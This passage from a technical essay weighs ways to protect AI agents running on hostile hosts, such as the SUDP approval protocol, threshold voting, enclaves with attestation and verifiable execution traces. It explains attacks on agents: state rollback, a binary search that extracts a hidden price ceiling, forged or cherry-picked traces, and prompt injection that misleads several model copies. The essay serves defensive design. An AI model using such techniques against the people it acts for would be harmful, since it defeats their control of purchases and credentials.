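5. The custodian crosses off *r*, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the *o* it received and verifies the signature. It then unlocks the credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

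If the host changes the price from $320 to $480 after the traveller approves, the hash of *o* changes and the signature no longer matches. If the host resends an old grant, the custodian rejects it because *r* is gone. The outside service doesn't have to change anything, since the custodian logs in or pays through the service's existing interface.

The hash protects only what *o* contains. If *o* gave the amount as 320 and left out the currency, a payment of £320 would match an approval that the traveller meant in dollars. Yu and colleagues therefore require *o* to include every field that affects what the operation does. The phone and the custodian must also encode *o* identically. If two different operations could produce the same encoded text, the host could swap one for the other without changing the hash.

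A grant can cover a fixed number of uses, or unlimited uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues intend the unlimited kind, a "standing grant", for repetitive, low-stakes tasks such as reading an inbox. A standing grant for purchases would put the traveller in roughly the same position as under the first view. The host still couldn't copy his credential, but it could trigger every purchase the grant allows.

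### The seven properties, and what they cost

Yu and colleagues list seven security properties. They use the first four in the table to test whether a system solves the problem against an attacker who controls the agent and the network. The other three concern an attacker who also breaks into the custodian.

| Property | What it requires | Does SUDP meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to an approval by the authorizer | Yes |
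| Operation binding | An approval covers one specific operation and no other | Yes |
| Use boundedness | Operations stay within the approved number of uses and expiry | Yes |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent does not reveal the secret | Yes |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the custodian's stored files does not reveal the secret | Yes |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period does not expose those of other periods | Yes, if the outside service lets the custodian replace and revoke credentials regularly |
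| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory during an operation does not reveal the secret | Only if the custodian runs in protected hardware |

The claim for the first three rests on a proof that bounds the chance of the custodian accepting an operation nobody approved, or accepting the same *r* twice. The bound is

*N*ε₁ + ε₂ + *q*²/2^λ

where *N* is the number of passkeys, ε₁ the chance of forging a signature, ε₂ the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, *q* the number of requests and λ the length of *r* in bits. With a 128-bit *r* and a billion requests, the last term is about 3 in 10²¹. The proof assumes an honest custodian and an honest display on the phone. Yu and colleagues have not yet checked the protocol with automated verification tools.

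The cryptography adds very little delay. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a complete SUDP call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, 0.76 milliseconds longer than a direct call with an ordinary token. Under a standing grant, each further call took about half a millisecond. But the test ran over a single machine's internal connection, emulated the passkey in software, and left out the time a person needs to read and approve a request. That time will be thousands of times longer than anything in the benchmark, and they leave measuring it to future work.

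### How SUDP compares with other systems

Yu and colleagues rated ten alternatives against the seven properties. One is the baseline, an agent that simply holds a token. Four manage secrets for agents: a setup based on HashiCorp Vault (a widely used store for passwords and keys), the credential proxy Aegis, a proxy arrangement for Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, and IronClaw, a secure runtime for agents. The other five are protocols that record who delegated authority to an agent: Authenticated Delegation, SAGA, OIDC-A, HDP and Agentic JWT.

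In the table, ✓ means the system meets the definition by itself. A circle means the system meets the definition only with an outside component, or in a configuration not guaranteed in its documentation. A dash means the public documentation does not establish the property.

| System | Agent taken over | Files stolen | Memory read | Rotation | Approval traceable | Exact operation | Within bounds |
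|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds a token | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Vault setup | – | ○ | – | – | ○ | – | – |
| Aegis | ✓ | ○ | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Agent SDK proxy | ○ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| IronClaw | ✓ | ✓ | ○ | – | – | – | – |
| Authenticated Delegation | – | – | – | – | ○ | – | – |
| SAGA | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ○ | – |
| OIDC-A | – | – | – | – | ○ | – | – |
| HDP | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ○ |
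| Agentic JWT | – | – | – | – | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| SUDP | ✓ | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Yu and colleagues warn that these ratings don't rank the systems' overall security. They applied their own strict definitions to public documents, and they say a missing mark reflects a system's purpose rather than its quality. SUDP's designers also drew up the list to describe the problem it solves, so its good result is expected. The table is more useful for comparing the other systems. Systems that manage secrets don't ask the user to approve each specific operation, and delegation protocols record the user's authority but leave reusable credentials with the agent.

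*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates how much the second gap matters on a hostile host. In its design, a separate key server issues a session key for the agent, and the website enforces the access rules that the user has set. The agent logs in by proving that it has the key, much as with Kroehl's envelopes, and the server gives each agent the key only once. In the design's example settings, the most trusted agents can use the key for two hours and the least trusted for five minutes.

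Even if the key is issued only once, the host can copy it and log in as the agent until the key expires. SUDP prevents this by never giving the host a key.

The custodian's location matters for the same reason. Yu and colleagues allow it to be a program on the agent's machine, provided the agent's output cannot influence it. That may be enough against prompt injection, but a hostile host can read the program's memory, so a traveller whose agent runs at flybynight.com needs a custodian on another host.

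### What the person approving can and cannot see

Like AP2, SUDP needs a screen that the host does not control. Otherwise the host could display "United, $320" while sending the traveller's passkey a request for "flybynight.com, $480", and the custodian could not tell that the traveller had seen something else. A device the traveller trusts must display the whole operation, in a fixed form, before the passkey signs.

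Even a screen that displays an operation accurately may not show the traveller what he is approving. SUDP lets an operation include long content, such as the text of an email, as a hash, and he can't tell from the hash what the email says. The phone would also have to obtain the text, check it against the hash and show it to him.

The phone also displays only what the agent proposes. If the host drops United's $320 offer and proposes flybynight.com at $480, the traveller sees a true description of a poor purchase. He may approve it because he has no reason to think a cheaper seat exists. Yu and colleagues exclude this problem from SUDP's scope. The protocol carries out what the authorizer signs, even if the decision was bad, and does not control which operations an agent proposes.

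The 1999 design does better here, although its cryptography is much simpler. The traveller's own computer receives the signed offers and compares them, so flybynight.com can't hide United's offer, though it can withhold its own. SUDP moves only the payment to a safe place. To protect the choice as well, a traveller using it would need to collect rival offers through a channel the host doesn't control.

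The host can also misreport the result of a purchase. The custodian sends the result to the agent, which runs on the host, so the host could report to the traveller that the payment failed and ask him to approve another. If he did, he would pay twice, even though each grant worked only once, as intended. A receipt sent directly from the custodian to his phone would show him that the first payment had succeeded.

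Per-operation approval can also fail because a person who receives many requests may stop reading them. It takes away much of the convenience of an agent that can work while its principal is asleep or offline.

The custodian becomes a valuable target. To use one credential, it decrypts the traveller's whole store, so an intruder who can read its memory at that moment could take all of his credentials. Protected hardware is one remedy. Another is to divide the power to sign among several machines, so that breaking into one is not enough to sign.

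### Requiring several hosts to agree

Borselius and colleagues worked out such a scheme in 2001. The principal sends *n* agents to *n* different hosts, each with the same requirements and one vote. Each agent gathers bids from the merchants and votes for the best one. A merchant needs *k* votes to make the sale.

An attacker has to corrupt *k* hosts to divert the purchase, and can block it by stopping the votes of *n* − *k* + 1 hosts, which leaves fewer than *k* votes. With five hosts and three votes required, both numbers are three. Borselius and colleagues say that *k* should be larger than the number of hosts the principal suspects, and they suggest *n*/2 + 1 when the principal knows nothing about the hosts.

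The votes can be parts of a threshold signature. Each machine uses its share of the private key to make a partial signature, and *k* partial signatures combine into an ordinary one without anyone having to reassemble the key. The RSA example from the first view can show the simplest case, where two machines must both sign. In that example, *n* was 33 (the public number, not the count of hosts), the private exponent *d* was 7, and the signature on 5 was 14.

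The principal splits 7 into the shares 12 and 15. They add up to 27, which is equivalent to 7 as an exponent because powers modulo 33 repeat every 20 steps. One machine computes 5¹² mod 33 = 25, and the other computes 5¹⁵ mod 33 = 23. Multiplying the results gives 25 × 23 mod 33 = 14, the same signature as before. A machine that knows only the share 12 cannot work out the other share, so it cannot sign alone.

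The principal can split the private key so that any three of five machines can sign. He picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the key, and gives each machine the height at a different point. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Real schemes use whole numbers and remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. Borselius and colleagues recommended an RSA scheme that Victor Shoup published in 2000, in which each machine does about as much work as for one normal signature. Shoup's scheme needs a trusted party to create the shares, but the principal can do that before the agents leave.

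They also considered a simpler arrangement in which the agents send votes that someone assembles into an authorisation. Letting the winning merchant assemble them is risky, because with enough votes it could authorise a different transaction from the one it offered. A neutral third party would be safer. A threshold signature on the exact offer also reduces the risk, because the partial signatures are valid only for that offer.

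A plain threshold signature doesn't limit what can be signed, so if *k* hosts collude, they can sign any document in the principal's name, including a loan. Borselius and colleagues therefore combine voting with the first view. The principal either creates a key just for this purchase and certifies it with his rule string *R*, or uses an undetachable signature that needs several machines. Colluding hosts can still choose a bad ticket, but a relying party that checks the rules will refuse the loan.

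### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each of the five hosts is corrupt with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that a sale needs three votes. The chance that at least three hosts are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three hosts out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The risk that corrupt hosts can divert the purchase is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for an agent on a single host. Changing *k* reduces one of the two risks, diversion or blocking, and increases the other, as the same calculation shows.

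| Votes required (of 5) | Chance that corrupt hosts can divert the purchase | Chance that they can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A traveller would normally rather miss a ticket than pay for the wrong one, which is a reason to require four votes rather than three. Requiring four also makes it harder for corrupt hosts to cause a double purchase. Suppose three votes are enough, two honest hosts vote for United, two vote for Delta, and the fifth host is corrupt and votes for both. Each airline has three votes, and the traveller has bought two tickets. If a sale needs four votes, any two winning groups share at least three hosts, so a double purchase would take three corrupt hosts.

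Honest AI agents could easily split their votes like this. The 2001 scheme assumes that agents with the same requirements and bids will choose the same offer, but a language model may weigh a cheap fare against a long stopover differently each time it runs. If the votes split two, two and one, no airline reaches three and the traveller gets no ticket, even though every host is honest. A fixed ranking rule, such as lowest total price among direct flights, would avoid this but would also remove much of the reason for using an AI agent.

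Voting may not need special cryptography. The principal could give five agents ordinary keys and certify that an order needs signatures from any three of them. The merchant would have to verify three signatures instead of one, which is little extra work for most purchases. In *On the value of threshold signatures*, Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson (2002) themselves presented a simple alternative, which they thought raised questions about the value of threshold signatures for mobile agents.

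*An Undetachable Threshold Digital Signature Scheme Based on Conic Curves* later continued the combined approach with a scheme meant to stop a host from forcing an agent into a poor purchase and to outperform the RSA version. No threshold scheme can prevent such a purchase once *k* hosts collude, because *k* partial signatures are enough to produce a valid signature. Claessens and colleagues considered the security of threshold schemes good but did not see how to deploy them in the electronic commerce of 2003.

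### When the hosts do not fail independently

The 0.9% figure assumes that the hosts fail independently. If the same company operates all five, one rogue administrator or one intruder in its control system may reach every machine. If that company has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the risk of diversion is 10%, the same as with a single host.

Partly shared causes of corruption also raise the risk considerably. Suppose each host still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but two of those ten percentage points come from a cause that corrupts all five at once, such as a flaw in software they share. The chance of at least three corrupt hosts rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%, and the shared cause accounts for most of that 2.5%. Adding more hosts with the same software cannot bring the risk below 2%.

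Five AI agents on five honest hosts may all send their requests to the same model vendor or through the same router, a dependence that mobile-agent researchers did not have to consider. Anyone who controls that vendor or router can control all five votes without compromising a host. Prompt injection could have a similar effect, because text that misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead the others. Using models from different vendors should help, though they may not fail independently either. The work on agent voting from 2001 to 2003 predates such models and gives no figures for this dependence.

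False information can spread between honest hosts as well. Borselius and colleagues describe a way to save effort in which each agent contacts only some of the merchants and tells the other agents the best bid it found. They warn that an attacker may then need to corrupt fewer than *k* hosts. If only one agent asked United for a price, its host can hide the $320 fare, and the other four agents will vote in good faith for flybynight.com at $480. The chance of this is 10%, because it requires only that one particular host be corrupt.

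The traveller can reduce that risk by having several agents ask each airline for a signed quote. If two agents on independent hosts contact United, its quote is lost only if both hosts hide it, and the chance of that is 1%. With three agents, the chance is 0.1%. The signatures prevent a corrupt host from inventing a cheaper fare in another airline's name.

Asking more often does not help if the airline misleads every agent. Flybynight.com could quote $300 to all five agents and add $180 in compulsory charges later. The agents would report the quote accurately and vote for it. Borselius and colleagues recommend making the seller sign its bid so that it cannot raise the price afterwards, but this works only if the bid states the full price.

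## Third view: protect the agent's execution from its host

A signed bid stops a seller from raising its price later, but the agent still has to choose between bids on someone else's machine. If the traveller's limit is $500, flybynight.com can respect that limit and still make the agent choose its own $480 seat over United's at $320. Supporters of the third view conclude that the agent's decision-making needs protection too, and should run where the host can neither read nor change it.

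If that were possible, the traveller would get a fair comparison of fares, and his agent could also carry its signing key and his price ceiling and buy while he was offline, without a custodian elsewhere or votes from other hosts. In *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, Hohl (1999) objected to relying on sending agents only to trustworthy hosts, because trust depends on the task. An airline may be a large and respectable company, but the traveller would not want to rely on its goodwill when his agent compares fares on its computer.

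### Computing with encrypted functions

The most ambitious proposal is to encrypt the program itself. In the model Claessens and colleagues describe, the user has a function *f* and the host has some data *x*. The user encrypts *f* and sends the result, E(*f*), to the host. The host applies E(*f*) to *x* without learning *f* and returns the encrypted result, which the user decrypts to get *f*(*x*).

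Suppose the traveller ranks flights by adding $150 to the fare for each stop, and wants to keep the 150 secret. He can use a kind of encryption in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(*a*) × E(*b*) = E(*a* + *b*)

The agent carries E(150) and the public encryption key. If flybynight.com offers a $300 flight with two stops, its server encrypts 300 and computes

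E(300) × E(150) × E(150) = E(600)

The server has scored its own offer but can't read the score. Only the traveller, who has the decryption key, can see that it is 600.

Sander and Tschudin developed this approach for mobile agents in 1998. A year later, Hohl noted that it handled only certain algebraic functions and that nobody had yet implemented it. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit*, from the same period, calls the idea appealing but lists theoretical and practical obstacles. Later work removed the restriction to simple functions. In *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, Gentry describes a "fully homomorphic" scheme that lets a worker without the decryption key compute any function of the encrypted data. An agent can hide its program by encrypting the program's text as data and having the host run a general-purpose interpreter on it.

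This is still very slow. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption and related methods at two to four orders of magnitude. At that rate, a two-second model reply would take between three minutes and five and a half hours.

The more basic problem, even with a fast version, is that the server ends up with E(600), which only the traveller can decrypt. This works for an agent that gathers information and brings it back to the traveller, but an agent that buys on the spot has to give the airline an answer the airline can read.

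### Why a readable answer gives the secret away

In 2001 Joy Algesheimer, Christian Cachin, Jan Camenisch and Günter Karjoth argued that encrypting the program cannot by itself protect an agent on an untrusted host. They assumed that the agent cannot contact its originator while it runs, and that the host has no access to a trusted element, such as protected hardware or an independent server.

Let *s* be the agent's secret state, *x* the host's input and *z* = *g*(*s*, *x*) the answer that the host can read.

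1. Everything needed to compute *z* is on the host, because the agent can't get help from anywhere else.
2. The host can copy the agent before running it. After seeing *z*, it can restore the copy and run the agent again with a different input, *x*′.
3. The agent can't refuse on the grounds that it has already answered. Any record it made of the first run disappeared when the host restored the copy.
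4. If the answer depends on the secret, then for some input two possible secrets give different answers. By trying that input, the host rules out at least one of them.
5. The host can repeat this until it has learned everything about *s* that the answers can reveal.

Encryption can therefore hide how the agent reaches its answers but not the answers themselves, and the host can collect any number of them.

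The host needs only a few answers to find a price ceiling. It can use the same halving search that would defeat a hidden limit under the first view, restoring the agent after each answer. Suppose the ceiling is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and the agent accepts any fare at or below it. If the ceiling is $500, the search looks like this:

| Run | Fare offered | Agent's answer | Ceilings still possible |
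|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $513 | No | 1 to 512 |
| 2 | $257 | Yes | 257 to 512 |
| 3 | $385 | Yes | 385 to 512 |
| 4 | $449 | Yes | 449 to 512 |
| 5 | $481 | Yes | 481 to 512 |
| 6 | $497 | Yes | 497 to 512 |
| 7 | $505 | No | 497 to 504 |
| 8 | $501 | No | 497 to 500 |
| 9 | $499 | Yes | 499 to 500 |
| 10 | $500 | Yes | 500 |

Each run halves the number of possibilities, so ten runs reduce 1,024 possible ceilings to one. A million would take only 20 runs. The host can then restore the agent once more and make a single offer of $500, and the traveller hears only about that last run.

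The host cannot practically work out a signing key even from a large collection of signatures, and the undetachable signatures of the first view rely on that. A price ceiling, a preference for direct flights or a willingness to wait until Friday is harder to protect, because it has few possible values and each answer from the agent helps the host narrow them down.

### A service that takes part without learning anything

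The argument fails if a party outside the host's control keeps a record of the first run. Algesheimer and her co-authors proposed a "secure computation service" for this role, an independent server that takes part in the computation but learns nothing about it. Their protocol uses a garbled circuit, a technique from the 1980s for evaluating a function once without seeing its inner workings. The protocol would apply to the traveller's ceiling roughly as follows.

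1. The traveller writes the test "is the fare at or below my ceiling?" as a circuit of simple logic gates that work on bits.
2. For every wire in the circuit he picks two random strings, called labels. One stands for 0 and the other for 1. He encrypts each gate so that a person with one label for each of its inputs can unlock exactly one label for its output.
3. Ten bits can represent 1,024 different fares, so he takes the ten pairs of labels for the fare and encrypts all 20 labels with the service's public key. The agent carries these, the encrypted gates and the labels for his own ceiling.
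4. The host picks one encrypted label from each pair, according to the fare it wants to offer, and sends the ten to the service.
5. The service checks that nobody has used this circuit before and that the request contains only one label from each pair. It decrypts the ten labels and returns them.
6. The host evaluates the circuit gate by gate and reads the answer, yes or no.

The service sees only random strings, so it learns neither the fare nor the ceiling. When the host submits a second fare, the service refuses, so the search in the table ends after one run.

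Claessens and colleagues describe this as the software equivalent of a trusted hardware module in every host. The traveller must trust the service not to help the host, because a dishonest service could decrypt all 20 labels and let flybynight.com try every fare. He doesn't need to trust it with his secrets. One service can work for many unrelated users, but it must be online when the agent decides, as the custodian must be under the second view.

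Comparing two numbers takes a circuit of only a few dozen gates, but running a language model would take an enormous one, and each circuit works only once. The method is therefore more plausible for one narrow step of an AI agent's work, such as the final test against the ceiling, than for the reasoning that leads up to it.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is too tangled to understand. Ideally, a host with the obfuscated code would learn no more than someone who could only submit inputs and see outputs. Claessens and colleagues cite a 2001 proof by Barak and others that no method can achieve this for every function.

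Hohl had already proposed protecting the agent for only a limited time. Its code would be obfuscated and given an expiry date early enough that no attacker could understand the code in time. But in 1999 Hohl acknowledged that nobody knew whether any obfuscation was hard enough, how to calculate a safe expiry date, or how much the method would slow the agent down. Claessens and colleagues thought the method might suit payment secrets that are valid only briefly.

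They were more doubtful about a related idea, in which part of the agent stays encrypted until certain data are present on the host. A dishonest host can supply the expected data.

Even perfect obfuscation would not hide the traveller's ceiling, because the search in the table uses only the agent's answers, not its code.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

Protected hardware can provide the trusted element that is missing from the host in the 2001 argument. When Hohl wrote in 1999, no manufacturer made suitable devices, and in 2003 Claessens and colleagues still thought trusted hardware too costly for many applications. Today Intel and AMD build it into server processors, and cloud companies rent it out. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research firm IDC, in which 18% said they used such hardware in production and 57% said they were testing it,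 for any purpose and not only for AI agents.

An enclave can protect selected parts of one program, as Intel's SGX does, or a whole virtual machine (a "confidential VM"), as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. In both cases, the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read the protected memory. An existing agent can run in a confidential VM with few changes, but its owner then has to trust all the software inside it.

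The traveller also needs evidence that his agent is running in an enclave, since a program outside one could falsely report that it is inside. Attestation provides this evidence. The details vary by manufacturer, but the main steps are these.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code it has loaded, called a measurement.
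3. The code in the enclave generates a new key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
4. The traveller's phone sends a fresh random number.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, the random number and the enclave's public key.
6. The phone verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the measurement matches the agent he meant to run and that the firmware has no known flaw.
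7. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the price ceiling and the agent's signing key with the enclave's public key and sends them.

If flybynight.com changes one line of the agent, the measurement changes and the phone sends nothing. If the site reuses a report from an earlier day, the random number is wrong.

Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory a confidential VM does not cover. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode that protects this memory. The software in the VM checks the GPU's own attestation and then encrypts everything that passes between the VM and the GPU.

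A measurement of the agent's program also leaves out its prompts, model and tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model. Omega, a system built by Bodea and colleagues, therefore hashes each of these components and combines the hashes into a single attested identity for the agent.

A confidential VM for a single agent took about 18 seconds to boot in Omega's tests, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 on one machine. Omega therefore runs many agents in one VM and uses the processor's privilege levels to keep them apart. It measures the unchanging parts once, then measures only the parts that differ between agents. Software that the agents can't tamper with checks each tool call against a policy, so an attested Omega system running on the host's own machine can enforce the kind of limits described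 under the first view.

Attestation gives the traveller a hash of the agent's code. Forough and colleagues stress that attestation is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it, and the traveller can interpret the hash only if he knows what the code does. In practice, someone he trusts has to inspect the code and publish the hash it should produce.

### What the hardware costs in speed

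In published measurements, running an AI model on a protected GPU reduces throughput, the amount of text the machine can produce per second, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as the model handled larger inputs and more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% with Mistral-7B and 21.1% with Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same type of GPU.

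The software configuration may account for much of such a spread. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without protection on one machine using Nvidia's newer B200. Protection reduced performance by about 1% to 3% on a well-configured system and by 30% to 40% with standard software. They attribute the loss to the encryption of traffic between GPUs and to a fixed overhead each time the main processor gives the GPU an instruction. That overhead matters less when each instruction covers many requests. Both work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test of the low figure would be welcome.

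Attestation itself seems to add little overhead once a model is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) compares a system that attests both the processor and the GPU with a plain confidential VM, and reports that the attested system is no slower.

Even with a 21% loss, the operator needs only about a quarter more hardware to do the same work, whereas encrypted computation slows the work by a factor of a hundred or more. This difference largely explains why current work on AI agents favours enclaves.

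### What an enclave leaves to the host

*AI Identity* (2026) describes code in an enclave as protected even from the hardware's owner. Taken literally, this description overstates the protection, and it doesn't cover what goes into the enclave or what happens when the enclave restarts.

**Inputs.** An enclave protects the agent's reasoning about the fares it receives, but it doesn't ensure that those fares are real. In the single-agent arrangement that Forough and colleagues sketch, external tools, search services and storage are outside the protected boundary or only partly inside it. If the agent opens an encrypted connection to United's website from inside the enclave, flybynight.com can't read or alter the $320 quote. It can still cut the connection, so that the agent sees one fewer airline. An encrypted connection also doesn't help with information that comes from the host itself, such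 as flybynight.com's description of its seats.

**Restoring an old state.** A host can return an agent to an earlier state by restarting its enclave from an old file, even though it can't rewind a running enclave by copying its memory. An agent that works for several days has to save its state to disk because the host can switch the machine off. The enclave encrypts the saved file with a key that only the same code on the same processor can obtain. The host can't read or forge the file, but it can keep an old copy. Suppose the agent saves its state on Monday, buys a ticket on Tuesday and then saves a new state that records the purchase. The host restarts the enclave with Monday's file. The file decrypts correctly, the code matches its measurement, and the agent tries to buy the ticket again.

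The same trick lets the host search for the price ceiling again. It restores Monday's file before each offer, and ten restarts reveal the ceiling without anyone breaking the encryption. An enclave escapes the 2001 argument only if something the host can't reset records which state is the latest. This could be a hardware counter that only goes up, or a server elsewhere that stores a hash of the newest file. Forough and colleagues accordingly list freshness as a security goal separate from secrecy and correct execution.

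**Physical access and side channels.** Omega's design assumes that the hardware works as intended. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels. Side channels are unintended clues, such as timing or memory access patterns, that let an observer infer what an enclave is computing.

Such attacks have already succeeded in the laboratory. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *VET Your Agent* that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. In 2025 several academic teams published attacks that relied on physical access to a server's memory. Chip makers have generally released updates in response to software attacks, but they have tended to respond to physical attacks by saying that they don't claim their products can resist someone with that kind of access.

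The reply is reasonable for a large cloud company, where few employees can touch the machines and intruders usually come in over the network. It gives little assurance to a traveller whose agent runs on a server in flybynight.com's own office. An attestation report identifies the type of processor and the code it has loaded, but not where the processor is or who has physical access to it.

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than breaking into one enclave. Anyone who has the key can sign a report stating that the right agent is running safely, even though it is running on an ordinary computer where the operator can see everything it does. The traveller's phone would accept the report and send the secrets until the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the key.

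### Checking the execution afterwards

Another approach is to require the host to prove that it ran the agent correctly, instead of relying on secrecy. *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) proposes that each host keep a log of the execution, called a trace. The trace needs to include only the values that came from outside the program, because the agent's owner knows the program and can recompute the rest.

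Hohl gives a five-line example. The last column of the table assumes that *z* starts at 3, a value added here for illustration.

| Statement | Host records | Owner's result on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Read *x* | *x* = 5 | *x* = 5 |
| *y* = *x* + *z* | Nothing | *y* = 8 |
| *m* = *y* + 1 | Nothing | *m* = 9 |
| Read *k* | *k* = 2 | *k* = 2 |
| *m* = *m* + *k* | Nothing | *m* = 11 |

If a host sends the agent on with *m* = 20, the owner can show that the host cheated. The full procedure has four steps.

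1. After running the agent, the host stores the trace. It signs a hash of the trace and a hash of the agent's final state, and sends both to the next host along with the agent.
2. The next host returns a signed receipt for the state it received, so it can't later claim to have received a different one.
3. If the owner becomes suspicious after the agent returns, he asks each host in turn for its trace and checks it against the signed hash.
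4. He runs the agent again with the recorded inputs. If his result differs from the state the host signed, the signature is evidence against the host.

Hosts exchange only a few signatures unless the owner asks for a check, so the method normally adds little overhead. But the owner must first suspect fraud, and by then the agent may have bought the ticket. Hohl therefore had each host re-run the previous host's work before continuing. This catches fraud at once but roughly doubles the computation. It also reveals each host's inputs to the next, and two neighbouring hosts can defeat it by colluding. Tan and Moreau (2002), in *Certificates for Mobile Code Security*, moved the checking to a trusted server, which certifies hosts that execute agents correctly. Yee had suggested mathematical proofs that a checker could verify by reading only a few random bits, but Claessens and colleagues found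 that producing such proofs still took a great deal of computation.

Hohl also listed frauds that this kind of trace does not reveal. The host can read the agent's data without changing the agent's state. It can lie about an input by recording *x* = 5 when the true value was 4. It can also make the agent buy something, then discard that agent and send on an untouched copy with a valid trace.

A trace hides nothing from the host, which can therefore still copy the agent's signing key and use it without running the agent. Claessens and colleagues suggest that the relying party ignore any signature that does not come with a linked proof of proper execution. The bank would then refuse flybynight.com's order unless a valid trace showed that the traveller's agent had decided on it.

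### Verifiable execution traces for AI agents

Vigna's check doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, because the traveller usually can't re-run a commercial model on his own computer, and the vendor may not reveal the random choices behind a reply. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a University of Southampton thesis, had already treated the agent as a black box and recorded only its inputs and outputs. Grigor and colleagues do something similar in VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), partly in response to cases where developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

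VET suits agents whose host runs only the connecting code and calls a model and tools over the internet. Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model, the tools and their web addresses. The document also contains hashes of the code that turns the agent's text into requests and extracts text from the replies, and specifies how to verify each component. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so a host that swaps in another model can't produce proofs that match it.

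Each call to the model or a tool then needs its own proof. An ordinary encrypted web connection doesn't provide one. Both ends share the same session keys, so a dishonest host could forge the model's reply. Grigor and colleagues solve this with "Web Proofs", which add a third party called a notary.

1. The host and the notary open the connection to the model's vendor together. Each holds part of the key material, so neither can complete the session alone.
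2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data and learns neither.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange, which works like a hash and prevents later changes.
4. The host shows the verifier the relevant parts of the exchange and keeps others hidden, such as its password for the vendor's service.
5. The verifier checks the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply fit the identity document, and checks that the agent's claimed output appears in the exchange.

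The complete trace is valid if every proof is valid and the steps fit together, so that what a tool returned is what the model received next. Grigor and colleagues show that if each component's proofs are hard to forge, so is the combined proof.

The notary must be honest and keep its signing key safe. The model's vendor and the tools must behave as described and not collude with the host. Several organisations could share the notary's role, or the notary could run in an enclave. The enclave version lengthened a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

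The table gives the average time for one short exchange. The proxy column is for a simpler alternative, in which an enclave relays the traffic and attests to it. The proxy handles the traffic in plaintext, so its enclave must also keep the contents secret.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
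| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, which holds for early messages, but by the 32nd message it exceeds threefold for four of the five models. This happens because each request repeats the whole conversation so far, and the overhead of a Web Proof grows with the length of the exchange, regardless of the model's size. Summarising older messages would keep the overhead down. Purely mathematical proofs of a model's computation are much further from practical use. The paper reports about 15 seconds for a single output of a network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of a modern language model.

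VeriTrade, an agent built to test the system, trades digital assets. It fetches public market data through an enclave proxy and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision through a Web Proof. Each proven decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a proxy. A few extra seconds hardly matter to an agent that trades periodically or buys an air ticket.

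A valid trace shows that an agent with the stated configuration produced the stated output, but not that it was the agent's only output. Flybynight.com could run the traveller's agent 20 times, collect 20 valid traces and show the bank the one that ends in a $480 purchase. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge such selective disclosure and note that a host can also delay results, influence the agent through timing, or present an old proof as new, because VET does not yet guarantee freshness.

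They suggest timestamps or public random values to deal with old proofs. The bank could issue a random number for each purchase and require it to appear in the trace. That would rule out last week's trace, but the host could still put today's number into all 20 runs. To prevent this, someone who sees every run, such as the notary or the model's vendor, would have to refuse to start a second run for the same purchase.

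## Fourth view: cap losses, trace them and reverse them

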